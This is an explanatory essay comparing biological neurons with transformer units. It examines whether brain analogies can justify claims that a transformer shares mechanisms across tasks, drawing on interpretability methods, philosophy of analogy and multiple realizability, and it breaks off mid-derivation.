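# Do analogies with biological neurons justify claims about transformers and what they share across tasks?

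## Transformers, their artificial neurons and biological neurons

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the vocabulary used to describe transformers comes from the study of the brain. Researchers speak of neurons and attention inside a model, and some report finding "concept cells" or a "language network". Whether these terms can support a conclusion about the model depends on what the parts they name do in the model and in the brain.

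### The artificial neuron

The artificial neuron began as a theory of the nervous system. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) set out to describe the nervous system in the notation of logic. They replaced the living cell with a device that is either on or off at each time step. The device is on if, one step earlier, at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs were on and none of its inhibitory inputs were. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is two and "or" if the threshold is one.

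McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of these devices can carry out a wide class of logical expressions, and they designed one on paper to reproduce the illusion that a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for only a moment. They added that differently wired nets, given other assumptions about the skin's receptors, would produce the same illusion. Their devices have fixed connections, whereas real nerve cells change with use, so they showed that an imaginary net with fixed connections could give the same results as a changing one. But they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thus introduced the first artificial neuron with a warning that two systems can compute the same results in different ways.

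Modern networks keep the summing and drop the strict on-off rule:

output = f(w·x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one per input. w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b shifts this sum up or down, and f is a nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs (2, 1, 3), weights (0.5, −1, 1) and a bias of −1, the total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so ReLU outputs 2. If the second input rises from 1 to 4, the total falls to −1 and the output is 0.

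The negative weight acts as inhibition, but it only subtracts from the sum, whereas any active inhibitory input stopped the 1943 neuron from firing. McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets with either kind of inhibition can replace each other, apart from differences in timing. The function f is needed because without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

### The biological neuron

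A biological neuron receives its inputs at synapses, its junctions with other cells. *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* describes how a signal crosses a chemical synapse, the common kind. An electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels along the sending cell's output fibre, the axon, and releases a chemical into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the far side and starts a current in the receiving cell. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* describes how one cell collects signals from thousands of synapses through its branching fibres, the dendrites.

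In the simplified textbook model that *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) sets out to correct, signals drift passively through the dendrites towards the start of the axon, add up, and either cross a threshold or do not. This is close to w·x + b. But dendrites also produce spikes, which *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews for the pyramidal cells of the cortex and hippocampus. The NMDA spike needs both a chemical signal and enough local voltage, so it detects inputs that coincide. It spreads only about 30 micrometres along a branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. Calcium spikes can last for hundreds of milliseconds and make the whole cell fire a burst. A branch can therefore apply its own nonlinear step before the cell body sums its inputs.

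A biological neuron outputs a series of near-identical spikes in continuous time, so its signal lies in when and how often it fires. An artificial neuron outputs a single number. The essay *A Neural Network*, which compares brain cells with the hidden units of OpenAI's GPT-3, likens that number to a firing rate and acknowledges that this averages away the timing of the spikes.

Learning in the brain happens largely at the synapse. Certain patterns of activity strengthen or weaken a connection for a long time (long-term potentiation and long-term depression), and the small spines on which many synapses sit can grow, shrink or vanish. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the network to calculate a correction for every weight. Hu and colleagues note that neuroscientists generally consider backpropagation implausible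 in a brain.

### One token through a transformer block

Suppose a language model must predict what follows "Marie filled the kettle and made some". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding of the last token, "some", contains no information about kettles. It is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a vector that each layer adds its result to and passes to the next layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

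A transformer repeats one block many times (96 times in GPT-3). Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the block as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. From each token's stream, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of "some" by the key of every token up to that point to get a score for each, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. With invented numbers, "kettle" might get 0.7, "made" 0.2 and the rest 0.1 between them. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream of "some", which now carries some information about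 a kettle.

An attention head moves information between tokens and does not have the form f(w·x + b). Its proportions differ for every text, whereas an artificial neuron's weights are fixed after training. The name "attention" is also a poor guide to biology. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that most cognitive neuroscientists would not call this operation attention.

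The feed-forward layer comes next and treats each token separately:

FeedForward(h) = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of the matrix W₁, together with one entry of b₁, supplies the w and b of one artificial neuron. These are the model neurons, and the block has no others. The matching column of W₂ determines what a model neuron adds to the stream when it is active. For instance, a model neuron that responds to text about hot drinks might make "tea" a more likely prediction. According to Elhage and colleagues, the layer typically has four times as many model neurons as the stream has coordinates, so a stream with 1,000 coordinates would feed 4,000 model neurons in each block. Among newer designs, Meta's Llama 3 multiplies each model neuron's output by a second weighted sum, and mixture-of-experts models split the layer into many sub-networks and run only a few per token.

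After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream of "some" into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Papers often use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream as well. "Unit" is a safer word for any single coordinate of a model's activity, whether in the stream or in the feed-forward layer, because the two kinds of coordinate differ. The function f acts on each model neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to study model neurons individually. Nothing singles out the stream's coordinates in this way, since, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole stream, and the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units whose strength stands for one property. They call a pattern of activity a representation when it carries information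 about something and later computation can use it.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple predictor to identify the past-tense sentences from those activations. If the predictor succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. A powerful enough predictor can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same predictor on random labels and counting only how much better it does on the real ones.

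In ablation, a researcher overwrites part of a model's activity with zeros or with its average value and measures how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needed that part, provided that removing a random part of the same size does less damage. No drop is harder to interpret, since a second circuit may have compensated.

For activation patching, imagine two identical radios playing different stations. A technician moves one component at a time from the first to the second, and when the second radio changes station, that component held the setting. In a language model the two "radios" are two runs, one on "The capital of France is" and one on "The capital of Italy is". The researcher copies an activation from the French run into the Italian run, lets the computation continue, and sees whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. With M for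 a score such as the preference for "Paris" over "Rome", one common measure is

(M_patched − M_Italian) / (M_French − M_Italian)

A value near 0 means that the transplant had no effect, and a value near 1 means that it reproduced the whole difference. A high value shows that the activation has a causal effect on the answer, but not how the model computed the answer.

How well a probe can read information from a model's activations doesn't reliably show whether the model uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Its tokens are patches of the image, plus one extra token from which the model produces its answer. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from a patch containing a shape more than 90 per cent of the time, yet transplanting those patches between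 images no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving a shape's activation from a two-shape image into the same shape's place in a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. These results come from one small model on an artificial problem, with 20 pairs of images.

In language models too, a probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text around them. They erased one grammatical property at a time from its last layer by removing every direction from which a linear probe could read it. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7. A probe could also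 tell whether a word begins a phrase, with 85 per cent accuracy against 59 for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the last layer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could detect a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the training task required it.

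In the most recent of these experiments, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that tells true statements from false ones, using Google's Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers split the model's activity into thousands of directions and ranked them twice, once by how strongly the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating directions that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. A probe can therefore work while relying mostly on activity that matters little to the answer, so a claim that a model *uses* a representation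 needs evidence from an intervention.

### What counts as a task

The boundary between tasks is less obvious for a language model than for a person who translates a letter and then adds up a bill. During its main phase of training, the model is trained on a single objective, predicting the next token, and translation, arithmetic and small talk are all text to continue. Later training on instructions or rewards adjusts the same weights, and the standard design has no part set aside for translation.

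In practice, researchers define a task by a set of prompts that exercise it, as Barez and colleagues describe. One much-studied task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Whoever assembles the prompts decides whether addition and subtraction count as one task or two.

The claim that "the model shares information between tasks" is therefore easy to get wrong. In one sense it is true by construction, since every prompt passes through the same weights (or, in a mixture of experts, through a selection from the same set). The narrower, more interesting claim is that the model uses the same units, directions or chain of components for two different sets of prompts. A model could share all its weights between two tasks and still handle them with largely separate parts of those weights.

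People who make the narrower claim often appeal to the brain, where cells and regions also serve more than one purpose. Does a likeness between transformers and brains give any reason to believe that a transformer reuses in one task what it learned in another, or must the evidence come from experiments on the transformer itself?

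## How a resemblance to the brain becomes an argument

Researchers compare transformers with brains for different purposes. Some take an idea from the brain and then test it, some borrow a method or a name, and some offer the resemblance as evidence about the model. The resemblance has to support a conclusion only in the last case.

### Four uses of a brain analogy

The discovery that meperidine relieves pain is a clear case of an analogy that only suggested a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on spasms when he noticed that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts, he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed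 it. The resemblance to morphine was a reason to run those tests, but the evidence that the drug works comes from their results.

The brain played a similar part in the design of the artificial neuron. McCulloch and Pitts turned the nerve cell into a simple threshold device, and we can judge a network built from later versions of that device by its performance, whatever nerve cells turn out to do. An analogy used this way can still waste people's time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched the spectra for the frequency patterns this would produce. Quantum theory later explained the spectra differently.

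The best recent example of a borrowed method comes from network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a graph whose nodes are regions. Researchers in that field measure structural connectivity, the fibres that physically join two regions, and functional connectivity, how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together in a scan. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) apply both measures to a transformer's attention heads. Two heads have a strong structural connection if the earlier one writes to the residual stream in directions that the later one reads, which the researchers calculate from the weights alone. Two heads have a strong functional connection if the sizes of their outputs rise and fall together over a long sample of text. Every head in a layer reads the same stream, so their outputs might vary together merely because the stream's vector grew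 or shrank. Li and colleagues therefore remove that effect, much as brain-imaging researchers remove a signal common to the whole brain.

An algorithm then sorted the heads into communities with strong functional connections. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, Li and colleagues compared these communities with a circuit of 26 heads that other researchers had already found. The circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the shop, and its heads fall into seven roles. Depending on the measure of functional connectivity, 81 or 85 per cent of the 26 heads were in the community that contained the most heads with their role, compared with 70 per cent in a copy of the model with random weights. A stricter score from 0 to 1, which is also higher when different roles are in different communities, was 0.37 or 0.41 for the trained model and 0.05 for the random one. In Meta's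 Llama-3.1-8B, where groups of four heads share some of their weights, functional connections were about twice as strong within a group as between groups.

Li and colleagues state that "the analogy is methodological only", and their evidence does not depend on findings about the brain. It consists of comparisons with a known circuit, a known design and a random control. The evidence also has limits unrelated to the brain, because functional connectivity is a correlation and the method leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain all the model's neurons.

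The same paper shows how a biological name can mislead. Li and colleagues use "resting-state activity" for what they record while GPT-2 processes 100,000 tokens of varied text. In brain imaging, a resting-state scan records a person who has no set task, whereas GPT-2 is doing what it was trained to do. The name makes sense for a baseline chosen without a particular task in mind, but a reader who took it literally might conclude that a transformer has an idle state.

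In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) use a likeness to the brain as evidence when they suggest that the capacities of deep networks may be more human-like than they first appear. They note that these networks predict human neural responses well in several domains. They add that researchers can reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal states, and that this structure seems to play a causal part in the model's grammatical behaviour. Of these findings, only the prediction of neural responses shows a resemblance between a model and a brain, since the findings about grammar do not depend on brain data.

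### The argument written out

Suppose someone wants to show that a transformer reuses in one task what it learned in another, and appeals to the brain. One version of the argument goes from a shared capacity to a hidden feature:

1. Brains can apply what they learned in one task to another.
2. Brains can do this because some of their cells take part in many tasks.
3. Transformers can also apply what they learned in one task to another.
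4. Therefore, transformers have units that take part in many tasks.

Another version starts from a feature that someone has already found in the model:

1. In brains, cells that take part in many tasks carry learning from one task to another.
2. Transformers have units that are active in many tasks.
3. Therefore, these units carry learning from one task to another in transformers.

A researcher has to look for the units to test the conclusion about a hidden feature, and has to ablate known units to test the conclusion about what they do, checking whether performance drops on both tasks. Both arguments are weak without the claim about why brains have the capacity, which people often leave out. A unit described as "active in many tasks" may be active during both translation and arithmetic without affecting the answer in either, just as a probe can find information that a model never uses.

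Both arguments are arguments by analogy. A source (here the brain) and a target (the transformer) are alike in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable rule for separating good arguments of this form from bad ones, though there are useful criteria.

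### What makes an analogy strong

Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy supports a conclusion, because a real similarity can be irrelevant to it. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", said of line segments, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of equal length to cluster together because swans of the same colour do.

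In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for arguments by analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, the known similarities must be causally related to the inferred one in the source, and the target must not lack anything essential to that causal relation. The Stanford entry accepts the general idea behind these requirements but finds them too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without observing anything. Benjamin Franklin had no causal theory when he predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning as they attract electricity in the laboratory. He based the prediction on twelve other properties that the two share, such as their colour, crooked path and power to melt metal, and he called for an experiment to test it.

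The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, reduces the test to two conditions. The known similarities must have a clear connection to the further feature in the source, and no known difference can break that connection in the target. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test the guess, Bartha takes the proof for rectangles, lists what it relies on, and checks whether any of those things is missing in three dimensions. Whether a difference matters therefore depends on why the similarities and the further feature are connected in the source.

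Bartha's conditions can rule out one analogy between brains and transformers without ruling out a similar one. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that some of the brain's large-scale organisation, such as the layout of the visual areas, seems to result partly from keeping connections short. That gives no reason to expect related units to lie close together in a standard transformer, whose units have no spatial positions and whose training doesn't penalise distance. The same difference doesn't weaken the claim that a model uses one direction for two tasks, unless someone thinks that brains reuse cells to save wiring.

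We can't tell which differences between brains and transformers matter until we know why brains share cells between tasks. The amount of training data is another example. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) puts a child's exposure to language at no more than about ten million tokens a year, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. At that rate a child would need 30,000 years to catch up. If brains reuse what they have learned because they have so little experience to learn from, a transformer is under much less pressure to do the same. If they reuse it because they have a limited number of cells, the amount of data is irrelevant, and we should ask instead whether the transformer is short of units.

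### From correlation to "does what humans do"

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how neuroscientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain justify their conclusions. They found many published claims that fit this pattern:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
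2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is that if a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do, and since the model does correlate, it does what humans do. The correlation often comes from brain scores, which measure how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity. This form of argument, modus ponens, is valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But anyone who accepts the first premise must also accept its contrapositive, the basis of modus tollens: if a model does not do what humans do, then it does not correlate with the human data.

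Vision models are a test of the rule that if a network correlates with human data, it does what humans do. Researchers can make a network label an obvious panda as a gibbon by altering the photograph in ways that people cannot see. The network plainly does not do what humans do in this respect, yet nobody concludes that it never correlated with human data. Researchers say that it needs different training or a better design, or look for something human-like in the mistake. Guest and Martin rightly object that the field is inconsistent, because it uses the rule when a model succeeds and drops it when a model fails. A network that correlates with human data and also confuses pandas with gibbons is a counterexample to the rule.

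Guest and Martin think that scientists would, on reflection, accept only the reverse statement, that if a model does what humans do, then it correlates with human data. That statement and an observed correlation don't establish whether the model does what humans do. Concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed it.

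Guest and Martin are mainly concerned with what models can teach about brains, but their criticism applies almost unchanged to claims in the opposite direction, that a transformer works like a brain. One of their own examples already draws a conclusion about the model: artificial networks correlate with brain scans; brains also correlate with brain scans, and contain the biological mechanisms of cognition; therefore, artificial networks contain those mechanisms too. Inferring a hidden feature from a capacity is wrong in the same way if someone treats the inference as a proof. Even if any system with units that serve many tasks will carry learning from one task to another, a transformer might do so without such units, for instance if separate parts of it had each learned the same thing from the training text.

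Reasoning from brains to transformers also makes one premise harder to defend, because the argument now depends on knowing how the brain produces the capacity. Guest and Martin point out that researchers do not yet know, or agree on, what the brain's mechanisms are. A transformer, by contrast, is far easier to check, since anyone who has the weights can ablate a unit or patch an activation and see what happens. Analogy is most valuable when such direct tests are impossible. For example, archaeologists could not question the potters who made ancient Moche pots in the Peruvian Andes, so they interpreted odd marks on the pots' necks by finding out what such marks mean to potters in Peru today (they show who owns a pot when several people share a kiln).

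Guest and Martin acknowledge that the charge of fallacy has a limit. Inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and scientists routinely reason that way. A doctor who infers measles from a rash does so, and her inference is good if she has considered what else causes such a rash. Similarly, a correlation between a model and a brain can support a claim about the model's mechanism, but how strongly depends on whether other mechanisms would produce the same correlation.

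### When different mechanisms do the same job

Multiple realizability is philosophers' term for the possibility that different mechanisms carry out the same function. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that he was attacking the view that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, and he thought it very unlikely that the same physical and chemical state occurs in all of them when they feel it. Temperature is a less contentious example. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature.

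Guest and Martin illustrate the danger with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Someone who knows only the clockwork one might reason that because it needs winding and both clocks tell the time, the other must need winding too.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, make the same point with two examples of reverse engineering. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and in 1708 the alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony. People check a copy of a substance by comparing its properties with the original's, and each match (whiteness, hardness, translucency) increases their confidence in the copy. The Soviet Union and its allies copied a computer, IBM's System/360, which went on sale in 1965. By 1971 they were producing machines that ran IBM's software but often differed internally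 from IBM's machines. The ES-1040, for example, combined several features for queuing instructions that no single IBM model had together. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who match models to brains by correlation or structural similarity treat the mind as if it were porcelain, while also holding that it is a kind of computer.

This is a good objection to inferring a mechanism from matching behaviour, but the example also shows that behaviour can reveal something about a machine's internal design. The Soviet-bloc machines had the same instruction set as IBM's, because they could not have run IBM's software directly without it. An observer who saw the software running could have inferred the shared instruction set but would have learned nothing about the circuits. Likewise, a resemblance between a brain and a transformer might support a claim about what information both represent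 without showing whether the same units or directions represent it in two tasks.

Even if minds are multiply realizable, the brain can still be a useful source of ideas. McGrath and Russin give the example of someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. The rules don't depend on the shape of the pieces, and people can play with coconuts in the sand. But an observer who saw that the pieces in the front row were all the same size and shape would have a good clue that they all move in the same way. McGrath and Russin conclude that facts about brains can help to explain the mind, even if something other than a brain could have a mind. Facts about brains can also provide clues about a transformer, as long as researchers then check how the transformer's own parts behave.

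### Constraints and convergence

Defenders of the analogy can reasonably reply that two systems solving the same problem under the same constraints may arrive at the same solution, as unrelated animals do when they adapt to similar environments. If only a few methods work for predicting language well, then a brain and a transformer that both do it are likely to share one, even though nobody designed either to resemble the other. A 2026 study of modularity, for instance, claims that groups of model neurons and brain networks converged in this way.

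Whether two systems will converge on the same feature depends on how tightly the problem restricts the solutions, and at what level of detail. Putnam used convergent evolution to support multiple realizability, since unrelated species arrive at similar traits, very probably by different physical means. Kodner and colleagues compare learning about human language from language models to learning how birds fly from aeroplanes. In the other direction, someone who had studied only birds would correctly expect an aeroplane to have wings, but might also expect them to flap, which would be wrong. So it is not enough to note that brains and transformers both process language. A convergence argument has to name the constraint, show that it applies to both systems, and show that it leaves no practical alternative to the feature in question.

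Cao gives a different reply, arguing that a function limits what can perform it. In the brain, information processing is closely tied to metabolism. Nitric oxide, a gas, carries signals between cells, and star-shaped cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses. If all of this counts as part of what the brain does, very few physical systems could do the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes that others also doubt that multiple realizability is as common as philosophers once assumed.

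Yet Cao's argument supports brain analogies less than it seems to. It shows that anything that did everything a brain does would have to be built much like a brain. A transformer has no astrocytes or metabolism, so by this reasoning it does not do everything a brain does, and the argument gives no reason to conclude that it must resemble one. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about the prospects for other mechanisms when the capacity is narrow and the conditions are restricted, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. Cao cites research on artificial networks in which the task strongly limits which designs are plausible, but also calls the same networks relatively successful alternative ways of realising a narrow capacity. Most experiments on transformers test narrow capacities, such as completing a sentence or classifying an image.

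### How much a resemblance should change a belief

Probability theory makes it possible to put the weakness of most resemblances into numbers. The numbers below are invented, and only illustrate the reasoning. Let H be the hypothesis that a transformer uses the same mechanism for two tasks, and suppose that a researcher starts out giving it a probability of 0.3. When a piece of evidence E comes in, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

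P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

Say that E is a resemblance to the brain, such as finding units that are active in both tasks. The researcher would expect to see it with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is shared. But many units are active for all sorts of reasons, so she would also expect to see it with probability 0.8 if the mechanism is not shared. The new probability is

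0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The resemblance has barely moved her. Now suppose that she runs a controlled experiment instead. She ablates a direction that the model needs for one task and checks whether the other task suffers more than it does when she ablates a random direction. If the mechanism is shared, the model passes this test with probability 0.7, and if not, with probability 0.1. If it passes, the new probability is

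0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

If H is true, a positive result in the experiment is less likely than the resemblance (0.7 against 0.9), but it is far better evidence because it would be so unlikely if H were false. It would take seventeen independent resemblances, each as strong as this one, to raise the probability of H as much. If the model fails the test, the probability of H drops from 0.3 to 0.125, the kind of response to failure that Guest and Martin found missing.

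An analogy may also have influenced the probability that the calculation starts from. The Stanford entry on analogy notes that the facts behind an analogy are often already known, so they can't raise a probability that already takes them into account. On one view, which the entry credits to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, analogies show that a hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to be worth testing. A researcher may well choose 0.3 rather than 0.03 because brains use some cells for more than one purpose. If she then treats the same fact as new evidence, she counts it twice.

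The number people most often forget to ask about in the example is the 0.8, the chance of seeing the resemblance without a shared mechanism. Researchers can sometimes estimate this chance by running the same analysis on a model that has learned nothing. Li and colleagues used the random copy of GPT-2 Small for this. It scored fairly close to the trained model on their simpler measure of agreement with the known circuit, and only the stricter measure clearly separated the two.

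## What in a transformer could correspond to a neuron or a synapse

Testing an analogy between brains and transformers requires first deciding which parts correspond. The obvious pairing matches each model neuron with one biological neuron and each weight with a synapse. This pairing reflects the artificial neuron's origins, but it leaves out attention and treats a biological neuron as if it only summed its inputs and applied one nonlinear function.

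### Imitating a single cell

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how far a neuron departs from that picture by training artificial networks to imitate a computer simulation of one. The simulated cell was a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with realistic dendrites and ion channels. Each network received the same random spikes as the cell's synapses and was trained to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

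They began with a much easier target, a simulated cell that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it crosses a threshold. A single artificial neuron given the last 80 milliseconds of input could imitate this cell almost perfectly. It scored 0.997 on a measure of how well it distinguished milliseconds with a spike from those without, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The realistic cell was far harder to imitate, and the network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 on the same measure and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by the Hebrew University's brain research centre, ELSC, puts the equivalent of one cell at around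 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons.

Most of this depth comes from NMDA receptors, which produce the local dendritic spikes that detect coinciding inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons modeled the cell just as well, though a single artificial neuron was still not enough.

Beniaguev and colleagues call the number of layers an upper bound on what is needed to imitate the cell, because a smaller network might exist that their training failed to find, and they tried only two types of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, then found much smaller ones. The seven-layer network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. A standard recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one moment to the next, predicted the same simulated cell's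 spikes about as well with 266,000. The design by Spieler and colleagues, which has slowly fading memory variables, needed 53,000, and a version that first adds up neighbouring synapses needed only 8,000. The results from these different networks still support the conclusion that the cell combines its inputs in a strongly nonlinear way and keeps track of its recent past. Accurate imitation took between 10 and 20 memory variables.

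A human cell may be more complex still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat cells from cortical layers 2 and 3. Networks of every depth tested imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. These are all simulations, so they omit anything about real cells that biologists have not discovered or have chosen to leave out.

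Replacing a cell with a seven-layer network also complicates the pairing of weights with synapses, because only the first-layer weights correspond to the cell's synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the deeper weights describe how that type of cell works, so learning at synapses would not change them. Backpropagation, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a transformer. Comparing a model's weight count with a brain's synapse count, or its model neurons with a brain's cells, is therefore close to meaningless.

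Complexity inside the cell can also change which wiring is useful. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks of units that Spieler and colleagues designed. Researchers can make each unit more complex without changing its connections. In these networks, the benefit of matching a unit's connections to the layout of the sensory input depended on how complex the units were. A wiring pattern that helps a brain may therefore be of little use in a network of simpler units.

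### Which claims the differences affect

Despite these differences, a model neuron and a biological neuron can be selective for the same thing. Selectivity describes when a unit responds, so a researcher can measure it without knowing how the unit combines its inputs. The differences matter when someone infers from selectivity how the response arises or what effect it has.

Spike timing matters for any claim that depends on cells firing together. A model neuron produces one number per token, so it has no spikes to synchronize with those of another model neuron. This matters less if the claim is only about average firing rates.

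Most biological neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them. A model neuron can do both, because its column of W₂ can contain positive and negative numbers. It can therefore make "tea" more likely and "petrol" less likely. This difference undermines inferences from brains about a model's circuits, such as that it must have separate inhibitory units, but has little bearing on whether the model represents hot drinks.

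Cortical circuits contain many loops, in which a cell's output affects its own later input. In a transformer, the activity for one token passes through each block once and never returns to an earlier block. The analogy with self-sustaining brain activity, which some theories use to explain short-term memory, therefore fails within a single pass through the blocks. Generating text creates a longer loop, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, and later tokens can attend to the activity computed for earlier ones.

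The difference people most often overlook is that a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. For a 1,000-token prompt, one model neuron has 1,000 activations, which the computer can calculate in parallel, whereas a biological neuron is in only one state at a time. Researchers who report that a model neuron was active therefore need to say at which tokens. They also need to say where they ablated it, because they can silence a model neuron throughout a text or only at the word "kettle", whereas destroying a biological neuron removes it permanently.

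### Why the choice of unit matters

Researchers looking for a transformer's counterpart to a neuron often record the coordinates of the residual stream because these are easy to extract. But a rotation of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe can remove a coordinate's apparent meaning.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and the model marks a plural noun with the vector (5, 0). Someone inspecting the coordinates would call the first a "plural unit". One model neuron reads the stream with weights (1, 2) and a bias of −4. Its total is 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 4 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If its column of W₂ is (0, 5), the neuron adds 1 × (0, 5) to the stream, which becomes (5, 5).

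Rotating the stream by about 53 degrees turns every vector (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), so the plural vector becomes (3, 4). If we rotate the model neuron's reading weights in the same way, (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2), and the neuron's total is still 3 × (−1) + 4 × 2 − 4 = 1. Its column of W₂ becomes (−4, 3), so the stream ends up at (−1, 7), which is (5, 5) after the rotation.

The general rule follows from the fact that a rotation matrix R and its transpose Rᵀ cancel out:

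W₁h = (W₁Rᵀ)(Rh)

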